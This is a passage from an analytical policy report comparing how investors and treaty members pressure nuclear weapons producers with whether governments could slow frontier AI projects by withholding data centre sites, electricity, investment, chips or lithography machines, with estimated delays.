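| Danske Bank (Denmark) | Opened its funds to more nuclear weapon producers |
| Allianz (Germany) | Announced in March 2025 that its sustainable funds could hold them |
| SEB (Sweden) | Allows dealings with producers based in NATO countries |
| PFA (Denmark) | Loosened a full exclusion, which lets it buy Airbus, Thales, BAE Systems and Boeing |
| Länsförsäkringar (Sweden) | Loosened a full exclusion |
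| Belfius and KBC (Belgium) | Reportedly loosened their restrictions |

In December 2025 the European Commission issued a notice on which weapons its sustainable finance rules treat as unacceptable. It named anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and stated that nuclear weapons were not covered. Twelve European financial institutions had asked earlier that year for a broader definition. The notice also applies in Austria, Ireland and Malta, which belong to both the EU and the TPNW. It doesn't require anyone to invest in nuclear weapons, so these three governments could still tell their own banks not to.

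### Norway's oil fund

The most important exclusion policy is Norway's. Other investors tend to follow the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue. ICAN (2026) notes that investors cite the fund's rules when they write their own, and Reuters recalls that the fund set a trend in 2016 when it dropped companies that earned 30 per cent of their revenue from coal.

The fund's rules for excluding companies date from 2004. A Council on Ethics advised which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, made the decision. In 2024 the fund excluded General Dynamics, L3Harris and the Indian company Larsen & Toubro for nuclear weapons work. Larsen & Toubro has claimed since 2021 that it makes no nuclear weapons or delivery systems, which suggests that it doesn't want to be associated with them. In 2025 the council recommended excluding two more makers of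 key components, according to its *Work under the various criteria*. The fund still had $6.1 billion invested in the 25 companies on PAX and ICAN's list, presumably because its own definition of a nuclear weapon producer is narrower.

Parliament suspended the system in November 2025. Nuclear weapons don't seem to have been the main reason. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that the fund's treatment of the American company Caterpillar had annoyed the US State Department, and the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* describes how the council was drawn into a political debate about Palestine. Under the Norwegian government's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global*, the council still identifies nuclear weapon producers, but only for "potential ownership activities", and no longer advises the bank to exclude them.

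In its report of 15 October 2026 on new rules for Norway's oil fund, a government-appointed committee proposed letting the fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026). It also recommended giving Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies in the portfolio (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (News in English, 2026) describes furious reactions from critics the same day. Parliament is due to vote in June 2027.

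The main argument for the change is consistency. Knut Kjaer, the fund's first chief executive, told Reuters that Norway buys arms from the same companies it bars the fund from owning. ICAN answers that a country can do business with a company without also seeking to profit from it. That seems right, because Norway needs fighter aircraft and has few places to buy them, whereas a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can easily do without a dozen. Neither argument depends on exclusion depriving the companies of money, which it probably doesn't, since other investors buy the shares. The change would matter more for reputation. The treaty's supporters hoped that disapproval would spread among investors in countries that had not joined, and the fund, which other investors copy most, may be about to reverse its policy.

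### What members' own laws cover

Few of the treaty's members seem to have explicitly forbidden their own banks to finance nuclear weapons. In Norwegian People's Aid's review of members' legislation, Antigua and Barbuda's law explicitly mentions financing, but it makes knowingly financing the production of a nuclear weapon a crime only for people who intend an act of terrorism. The review may not record every law that mentions financing.

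In other countries, a prosecutor would have to show that a loan falls under a general ban on assistance. The acts that Ireland and Niue passed to implement the treaty allow companies to be punished as well as people. New Zealand's 1987 act forbids "aiding, abetting or procuring" the manufacture of a nuclear weapon, and Austria's criminal code treats someone who aids a crime as equivalent to the person who commits it. The question is least hypothetical in South Africa, where officials can authorise acts that the law otherwise prohibits.

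Norwegian People's Aid wants every treaty member to give its financial sector clear guidance in domestic law. This would cost members little, since almost none have banks with much to lose. It would also settle, at least within those countries, whether financing counts as assistance.

### Missile parts and Britain's missiles

None of the 25 companies is based in a country that has joined the treaty. The umbrella states supply parts, and none of them has joined either.

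France gets the most help from them, through Airbus's half-share of ArianeGroup and its smaller stake in MBDA, which make France's nuclear missiles. Italy's Leonardo owns another 25 per cent of MBDA, which is also working on the next air-launched missile. If Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Italy all joined the treaty, Airbus and Leonardo would have to leave the nuclear business. France would probably arrange for a French company to buy their stakes, and one French company, Safran, already owns the other half of ArianeGroup. France would face a real shortage only if essential engineers or factories were outside the country and it could not replace them quickly.

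Airbus shows no embarrassment about the work. In November 2025 its chairman publicly called on European countries to acquire new nuclear weapons.

Britain depends much more heavily on foreign supply. It builds its own warheads and submarines, but the Trident II missiles that carry the warheads are American. Britain draws them from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and the United States helps to maintain them. The guidance system comes from the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts. The Pentagon says Draper has "unique knowledge" of how the whole system works. Draper is a non-profit with no outside investors, so a campaign to sell its shares could not affect it.

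Only the United States makes a missile that Britain's submarines could carry without years of redesign, so in this case it could cause a shortfall alone. Britain was similarly dependent in 1962, when the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile on which Britain had based its plans for a future nuclear force. The British prime minister had to negotiate for American submarine missiles instead. But the United States is a nuclear-armed state that opposes the treaty and wants Britain to stay armed. If it did refuse to supply Britain, the missiles already on British submarines would remain usable until they needed maintenance that Britain could not do.

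### Uranium from Kazakhstan

Uranium is the only nuclear material that treaty members supply in large quantities. Among members, Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium and Namibia usually mines about a tenth. Market share alone does not make this supply a chokepoint.

Kazakhstan sells its uranium for power stations, under agreements that rule out military use. The TPNW does not prohibit this trade, and its preamble affirms its members' right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The NPT requires international inspection of uranium sold to countries without nuclear weapons, but not of uranium sold to the five nuclear-weapon states, so exporters to those five rely largely on the buyer's promise to use it for electricity. On paper, Kazakhstan already refuses to supply weapons. To refuse anything more, it would have to stop supplying power stations and lose much of its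 export income, which the treaty does not require.

A more serious worry is that a government can burn Kazakh uranium in its reactors and save its own for bombs, just as a loan for airliners frees a company's other money for warheads. But bombs need very little uranium. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, the explosive part, of which an enrichment plant might recover 4. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its rough measure of what one bomb needs, so one bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium.

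A state that made 100 such bombs a year would therefore need about 600 tonnes of uranium. The world mines around 60,000 tonnes a year. If Kazakhstan and Namibia stopped selling uranium, about 30,000 tonnes would be left, 50 times what that state would need. Power companies would compete for it and the price would rise sharply, but a government that wanted warheads would supply its arsenal first. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan also have their own uranium mines.

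Most of the older nuclear-armed states don't need new uranium for warheads. The United States, Russia, Britain and France announced decades ago that they had stopped producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. They have large stocks, and they can reuse the material in old warheads. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that about 2,400 warheads were not available for military use at the beginning of 2026, most of them retired and waiting for dismantlement. The uranium and plutonium decay far more slowly than tritium. Half of a quantity of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer.

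India is the most likely exception. It still makes material for weapons, its own uranium ore is low-grade, and it has bought uranium from Kazakhstan for reactors under international inspection. When the countries that control nuclear exports agreed in 2008 to allow such sales, critics objected that the imports would free India's domestic uranium for bombs. Kazakhstan's refusal to sell could force India to choose, to some extent, between electricity and warheads, but only if other sellers also refused. Canada, Russia and Uzbekistan have all sold uranium to India, and none of them has joined the treaty.

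## Could refusing land, electricity or investment slow a frontier AI project?

Dozens of governments are trying to attract data centres, so a developer refused by one country can look elsewhere. The leading American developers also have most of their capacity at home, where no foreign government can refuse them land or electricity. If every foreign host turned them away, they would probably lose months of growth rather than years. Chinese developers rent more of their computing abroad and would have more trouble replacing it.

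### Where the data centres are

Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. In late November 2026 its database covered 99 sites with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The five largest sites are all in the United States. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic and an Oracle site in Texas that serves OpenAI. China had three of the 60 largest in July, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

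The database is incomplete. The 86 sites it covered in September held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a fuller picture by using customs records and production data. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world total at 5 per cent. Smuggling makes all these figures less certain, since some of the chips recorded as going to Malaysia probably went on to China.

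The share of new AI compute going to countries other than the United States has been shrinking. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter that cites Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Planned capacity is harder to count, because companies announce more than they build and some countries disclose very little. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned clusters up to 2030 but left out China for lack of information. The most ambitious foreign plans are in the Gulf. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the combined target of announced projects in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at 8 to 10 gigawatts. Epoch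 AI, in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), doubts that the Gulf was ever going to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, because its workforce and electricity output are small compared with those of Europe or the rest of Asia.

### The largest foreign hosts

Only one of the world's five largest sites in an autumn version of Epoch AI's list was foreign, the 473-megawatt DayOne Nusajaya in the Malaysian state of Johor. DayOne is a Singapore company that began as the international arm of a Chinese data centre operator. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has since overtaken Nusajaya.

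| Host | Main AI sites | Position on the TPNW |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas sites, both in Johor | State Party |
| UAE | Stargate UAE, planned at 1 gigawatt for OpenAI | Has not joined |
| Saudi Arabia | Amazon's planned $5.3 billion hub in Riyadh; up to 600,000 Nvidia chips for the state-backed company Humain | Has not joined |
| India | Google's planned gigawatt-scale hub in Visakhapatnam | Has not joined; possessor |
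| Norway | A site near Narvik, with cheap hydropower | Has not joined; umbrella state |

Like Norway, the other Nordic countries have cool climates and mostly fossil-free electricity, and are outside the treaty. Among the treaty's members, Ireland has many ordinary cloud data centres, and Indonesia and Thailand are building more. Malaysia is the only member with one of the largest AI sites.

Malaysia's membership of the nuclear ban treaty is weak evidence that it would refuse a data centre. It had no foreign nuclear weapons to remove when it joined, but refusing AI companies would mean giving up a lot of investment. Amazon and Oracle have each put $6 billion into sites along the Strait of Malacca, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). The Malaysian government expects data centres to create many jobs, with up to 90 per cent going to local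 workers.

War has already tested the Gulf hosts more harshly than a refusal would. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Work there "never stopped", an executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and the first 200 megawatts are almost finished. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* reported no confirmed completion date for the rest of the gigawatt. The Middle East Institute calls the Gulf the largest build-up of compute outside the United States and China, but that is probably truer of planned capacity than of what is already running.

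### Training can go almost anywhere

A training run produces a file that can be copied elsewhere, so the developer doesn't need a site near the people who will use the model. Northern Norway, west Texas and Abu Dhabi are all possible sites, so they have to compete with one another.

Services are somewhat less flexible. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a trip of 2,000 miles and back takes about 32 milliseconds. A chatbot usually takes several times as long to produce its first word, so its user will not notice the difference. When OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi site, it said the site could serve up to half the world's population within a 2,000-mile radius (Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*). Mumbai and Riyadh are both inside that circle, so a data centre in either could serve many of the same people if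 the UAE refused.

Some computing does have to happen near its users. In the opinion newsletter *Who are all those AI data centers for?*, kdwalmsley gives self-driving cars, smart electricity grids and live translation as examples, and expects that work that can tolerate delay will go wherever computing is cheapest. Law can also tie a service to a place without any technical need, as when a country requires its hospitals to keep patient records within its borders.

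If a government refuses a site that would have served its own hospitals under such a rule, the developer cannot serve them from abroad. The developer loses those customers, and the hospitals lose the service. If the government refuses a training site instead, its hospitals lose nothing, and the developer trains the model somewhere else. A host therefore has the most power over the services its own people use and the least over training, which a government worried about advanced AI would most want to stop.

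Foreign governments may never be asked to host the most important training runs. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, recommended keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while providing less powerful computing to other partners. If Washington follows that advice, most host countries will be able to refuse only the computing used to run finished models.

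### Electricity is scarce because of time

Power is a small part of what an AI data centre costs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that electricity for one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while the chip rents for over $15,000 a year. A developer therefore gains more from starting early than from cheap power.

Developers have paid heavily for speed. The Next Web reports that xAI, now SpaceXAI, was spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines because it could not get clean energy quickly enough. The Gulf was attractive partly because it promised fast permits, though a researcher cited by Epoch AI found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

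A host could gain leverage if American sites became too slow to build. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote in June 2026 that American projects still move faster than those in most countries, but that constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were tightening. Sites are also getting larger. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the biggest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the record would rise from 1.2 gigawatts to about 5 in the summer of 2028, matching the whole campus that the UAE plans around Stargate. Few places could supply that much power to one site, and those few could ask for more in return. Developers might get round this by training one model across several smaller sites, which they already do to some extent.

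Energy prices still matter for projects that are not yet built. OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. When the war pushed up gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70 per cent, Epoch AI expected running data centres to stay open but thought that a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs could stop some planned ones from being built. A government could probably discourage AI projects more quietly with an electricity tariff than with a ban, but the projects would still go elsewhere.

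### Governments that have said no

Several governments have stopped or rationed data centres, and their reasons were electricity, land and water.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Data centres were using about 7 per cent of its electricity by 2020, and the country has little land and few sources of renewable power. The pause lasted until January 2022, after which the government approved small amounts of new capacity under efficiency rules. During the pause, developers who wanted to serve Singapore went across the strait to Johor or to the Indonesian island of Batam. Singapore's refusal contributed a good deal to Johor's growth into one of the world's largest data centre hubs. Johor has since become more selective, and in 2024 a state committee rejected nearly 30 per cent of applications in order to protect local power and water.

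In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped new data centres for a year from July 2019 because grid capacity and land were running short. A bigger dispute followed over Meta's plan for a very large site on farmland at Zeewolde. In February 2022 the national government banned new data centres above 10 hectares and 70 megawatts for nine months, arguing that they used too much space and renewable power for the benefits they brought. It later made the restriction permanent, except in two areas in the north. Meta gave up on Zeewolde and the same spring announced a data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain, though it did not present the Spanish site as a replacement.

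Ireland's restriction lasted longer. In 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to ration connections, and the national grid operator expected to make no new ones around Dublin until 2028. Data centres were already on course to use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity. In December 2025 the regulator agreed to new connections for operators with enough of their own generation or storage to match their demand. Over those four years some operators looked to London, Frankfurt and Madrid, and others planned to generate their own power from gas. Ireland belongs to the TPNW, but the dispute did not concern the dangers of the technology.

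Even Texas, which has more of the sites in Epoch AI's database than any other American state, paused grid approvals in August 2026. By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand there, most of it for data centres, while the record peak for the whole Texas grid was about 85 gigawatts. A pause on approvals does not affect sites that are already running. Developers could also build in the other 49 states, though the pause is too recent to show where they will go.

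No national government is known to have refused a data centre because it thought advanced AI was dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders came closer than any of these regulators in December 2025, when he called for a US-wide halt to building AI data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Congress has not adopted his proposal.

Singapore's problem was its own power supply, and a data centre in Johor solved it. A government that feared what an AI system might do would gain nothing from moving the data centre 30 kilometres. The moratoria worked for the governments that imposed them, but are poor evidence that refusing sites can slow AI development as a whole.

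### OpenAI without its foreign hosts

A refusal constrains a project only if the remaining supply is smaller than what the project needs. OpenAI's published plans give figures for this shortfall condition. The Decoder reports that the company aimed to secure 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2029 and says it has already done so. OpenAI contracted three of those gigawatts in the latest 90 days. Its first foreign site, Stargate UAE, is planned at 1 gigawatt.

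If OpenAI needs all 11 gigawatts, the UAE can leave it 1 gigawatt, or about 9 per cent, short by refusing. The other 10 gigawatts are in the United States, so no foreign refusal can leave OpenAI short if it needs only those.

The 9 per cent is easier to understand as a delay. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If OpenAI's capacity grows at the same rate and its sites use similar chips, a 10-gigawatt fleet has as much computing power as the planned 11-gigawatt fleet would have had a few weeks earlier. The delay in years is ln(planned ÷ remaining) ÷ ln(2.5), where ln is the natural logarithm.

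| Who refuses | Capacity left | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE, after the first 200 megawatts | 10.2 of 11 gigawatts | About one month |
| The UAE, for the whole site | 10 of 11 gigawatts | About five weeks |
| Ten foreign hosts, for 1 gigawatt each | 10 of 20 gigawatts | About nine months |

The last row uses OpenAI's early hope, reported by Capacity Media, of building ten sites under its programme for other countries. The figure of 1 gigawatt per site is an assumption. OpenAI has been moving away from that scenario of its own accord, pausing the British project and dropping a Norwegian one. There is still demand for the Norwegian site, because Microsoft also agreed in 2025 to rent computing near Narvik.

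The table assumes that OpenAI never replaces what it loses. At the rate of its latest contracts, it could sign for another gigawatt in about a month, and Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. So a refusal by the UAE would have to last up to two years to have its full effect, and every other possible host would have to refuse to replace the lost capacity, because a single American state such as Ohio could undo a refusal by nine foreign governments.

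The estimate could be too low for two reasons. First, growth of 2.5 times a year makes every loss look brief. If capacity grew by only 50 percent a year, the UAE's refusal would set OpenAI back nearly three months. Second, OpenAI has contracted for far more capacity than it is running. Epoch AI converts an earlier disclosure by the company into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power relative to an H100 chip, which would draw about 1.4 gigawatts at the efficiency of OpenAI's Texas site. Losing 200 megawatts of finished capacity in Abu Dhabi would be a bigger setback while the total is that small.

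However, Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A developer short of capacity can outbid a cloud company's other customers, who would then bear much of the shortage. It can also rent from a rival. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX has been renting some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The same calculation can cover the whole industry. If all the AI compute outside the United States and China disappeared and nobody rebuilt it, the world outside China would lose a fifth of its compute (18 parts in 90). At the current growth rate, it would recover in about three months. More than a hundred governments would have to act together to cause that loss, and even then owners would ship their chips to the United States, up to the limit of what its grid could power.

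### Chinese developers depend more on foreign hosts

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so some Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries and develop their models there. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 24 per cent of China's compute would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026, and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to iG. Three-quarters of those data centres are in Southeast Asia. If their share of the computing is similar, that region would supply about 18 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026. The institute warned that compute abroad is hard to measure, because cloud providers rarely say who their customers are.

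Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand are all members of the TPNW. Together with Singapore, they could probably do more to slow a Chinese frontier project than the Gulf could do to slow an American one, because their refusal would be harder to get around. An American developer that loses a Gulf site can take its chips home, but a Chinese developer usually cannot legally take the same chips to China and has to find another country where it can rent them.

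Southeast Asian governments have shown no wish to refuse Chinese data centres. Alibaba's cloud company opened its sixth data centre in Malaysia on 19 November. The pressure has come from Washington, which announced rules in November requiring data centres in other countries to get an American licence before supplying Chinese firms with significant AI computing power. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expect Malaysia to lose the most. They also note that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, a loophole that no Southeast Asian government could close.

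### What would happen if state funds withdrew

Several governments own parts of the leading developers through investment funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and is a founding partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Saudi Arabia's Humain said that month that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Norway's oil fund owns a little over 1 per cent of each of the large listed technology companies. The funds seldom publish their exact stakes in the private developers, but they are all minority owners.

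The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar together have more than $5 trillion, and none of these countries belongs to the TPNW. Some members, such as New Zealand, also have funds, but New Zealand's manages only roughly $50 billion.

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE have pledged roughly $2.5 trillion in technology investments linked to the United States, according to CSIS. That is about half of everything the four Gulf countries' funds own, so a large part of the money is likely to arrive slowly or not at all. Epoch AI estimates that actual Gulf investment in AI is in the tens of billions of dollars a year.

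The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, and companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. If the Gulf states supplied $50 billion a year, withdrawing it would cut the world total by about 5 per cent. Most of the rest comes from the cash flows of companies such as Microsoft and Google, and from bond markets.

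Refusing investment could affect a single developer more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so a Gulf fund that pulled out of a $10 billion investment would withdraw the equivalent of a fifth of the 2026 sum. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that "easily $100B or more" was available in the Middle East and thought the money important enough to pursue, although he objected to enriching dictators.

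The effect of such a withdrawal depends on timing. A fund cannot take back money that a developer has already spent on chips. If it sells its shares to another investor, the developer loses no money, as with shares in nuclear contractors. If it refuses to join the next funding round, the developer has to find another investor or accept a lower price for its shares. Refusing would work best in a bad market, when other investors were nervous too.

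Outside money may also matter more soon. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large American technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, forcing them to borrow more or draw on savings. But in August, after studying Anthropic's finances, it concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Lenders hoping to profit from AI are still easier to find than sites with a gigawatt of power.

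### Sites and capital in exchange for chips

The Gulf governments offered land, electricity and money because they wanted something in return. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United States promised to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A Saudi package announced the same month included over $80 billion in investments between Saudi and American companies. Both deals became easier when the Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's rules limiting chip exports to most countries.

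A host in such a deal has something to lose by refusing. If the UAE closed the campus to OpenAI, it would risk its chip imports, and with them its plan to depend less on oil. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that middle powers are generally in a weak position because they control neither the compute nor the models they need. That claim is too broad for countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, but it fits a country that contributes sites and money.

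The UAE is also becoming a bigger customer of OpenAI. On 2 November its state oil company ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 announced a partnership with OpenAI to use its models in planning oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each such agreement gives both OpenAI and Abu Dhabi more to lose from a falling-out.

The May 2025 agreement had another condition that weakens the UAE's leverage as a host. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on its own soil. If it later threatened to switch off the data centres at home, it would therefore have helped to pay for at least as much capacity that it could not switch off.

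## Could withholding chips or chipmaking machines do more?

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits on AI chips, so a chipmaker that lost access to them would have no other supplier. The chip supply chain has several stages like this, and a refusal at one of them could set frontier AI projects back by a year or more. Losing a data centre site could set them back by only a few weeks, because a developer refused a site in Abu Dhabi can build in Ohio. But the governments that could withhold chips or chipmaking machines all rely on the United States for protection, and none is known to have tried to slow AI in this way.

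### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A fabrication plant, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, and the fab repeats the process dozens of times to build the circuits. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines for mass production. For coarser patterns, fabs use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which both ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make.

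ASML would take the longest to replace. It shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology for mass production only around 2019. China still can't make such machines, according to *Wat is de Match Act*, an explainer from the Dutch regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML's mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and its light source from its own division in San Diego, so the German and American governments could probably stop production as well.

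The fabs belong mainly to Taiwan's TSMC. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. These figures include simple chips for cars and household goods, so they understate how much AI developers depend on TSMC. Even TSMC takes years to build a fab. It announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

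AI processors also need very fast memory beside them. They usually use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. South Korea's SK hynix had 50 per cent of high-bandwidth memory revenue in the second quarter, Samsung had 33 and the American company Micron had 18, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). These shares are rounded. For DRAM as a whole, the two Korean companies had 67 per cent, Micron 21 and China's CXMT 9, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Micron makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so even the American supplier depends on the same group of countries.

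The spare supply of memory, S − D in the shortfall condition, is close to zero. The research firm Counterpoint expects the main new memory fabs to start production only in 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). DRAM revenue was nearly five times as high in the third quarter as a year before, mostly because prices had risen, and buyers were competing for supply instead of bargaining over price. A country that withdrew even a tenth of the world's memory would leave some buyers short at once.

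Japan's strength is in materials. By the usual industry estimates, Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the photoresist for EUV machines and about half of all silicon wafers, and one of them, the food company Ajinomoto, makes the insulating film inside nearly all high-end processors. Japan's experience with South Korea shows that such a position can erode when it is used. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own producers, Liu (2026) writes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, a commentary for Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, it had permanently lost some of those sales.

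None of the main suppliers belongs to the TPNW. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are umbrella states, and Taiwan, which is not a UN member, buys most of its weapons from the United States. Treaty members have smaller roles in the supply chain. Ireland hosts an Intel fab with EUV machines, and Malaysia tests and packages roughly an eighth of the world's chips.

### A one-year halt in deliveries

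A supplier that stops deliveries keeps a developer's compute from growing but does not take away the chips it already has. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and expects 2.5 times as much each year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that sales of AI computing power have grown. If it gets no chips for a year, it will have 100 units instead of 250, or 40 per cent of what it planned, and be a year behind.

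The later effect depends on what the factories do in the meantime:

| Units of compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| No chips for a year, then deliveries as first planned | 100 | 475 | 1,413 |
| No chips for a year, and factories stop expanding for that year | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| Chips still arrive, but fabs get no new machines for three years | 160 | 220 | 280 |

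In the second row, the factories have kept growing and selling to others, so the developer gets its planned 375 units in the second year. It is then less than four months behind, and after three years about six weeks behind. If the suppliers had stored the chips they withheld and sold them all afterwards, the developer would catch up completely. In the third row, the developer stays a year behind permanently because the whole industry has lost a year of expansion.

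The last row shows what would happen if the Netherlands refused to supply machines. The fabs would keep their existing machines and continue making chips, so the example assumes that the developer still receives 60 units a year, as in the year before the refusal. The developer is only six months behind after one year, but nearly two years behind after three. This somewhat overstates the delay, because designers get more computing out of each wafer with every new generation of chips, and TSMC could switch wafers from phones to AI. But ASML could also stop servicing the machines it has already sold. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, estimates that this would start to hurt a fab after 12 to 18 months.

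The faster a developer's stock of chips is growing, the further a one-year halt leaves it below its plan. With 2.5-fold growth a year, three-fifths of a developer's chips arrived in the past twelve months. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, only a third would be that new. A one-year halt would then leave the developer with 100 units instead of 150, a smaller shortfall, though it would still be a year behind.

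Throughout the halt, the developer can use its 100 units to serve customers or train another model as large as its last one, and it can move chips from serving to training. Refusing new chips also does very little about a model that already exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI.

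Better methods would also make up for some of the missing chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, the developer's 100 units could do after a year what 300 units do today. Without the halt it would have had 250 units, equivalent to 750 today. Its effective compute would normally grow 7.5 times a year, so the halt delays it by ln(2.5) ÷ ln(7.5) of a year, or about five and a half months. At the high end the delay is a little over two months. Researchers need compute to find better methods, though, so a halt would probably slow this progress too, and the true delay would be between these figures and a full year.

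### Whom a refusal would hit

Withholding chips from one developer alone would be hard. TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia and other designers, which sell them to cloud companies that rent them to developers. If Taiwan told TSMC to make nothing that would end up at OpenAI, Nvidia would have to police its customers, and OpenAI could still rent chips that a cloud company had bought earlier. Taiwan could more easily cut off everyone, but that would include hospitals, universities and its own companies.

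Taiwan would also lose a great deal of money if it refused to supply AI chips. TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 68 per cent of it, about $32 billion, came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Some of that category is ordinary computing, but a government that refused only the AI part would still give up far more than the treaty's members did when they promised not to host nuclear weapons.

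### The Dutch refuse China at America's request

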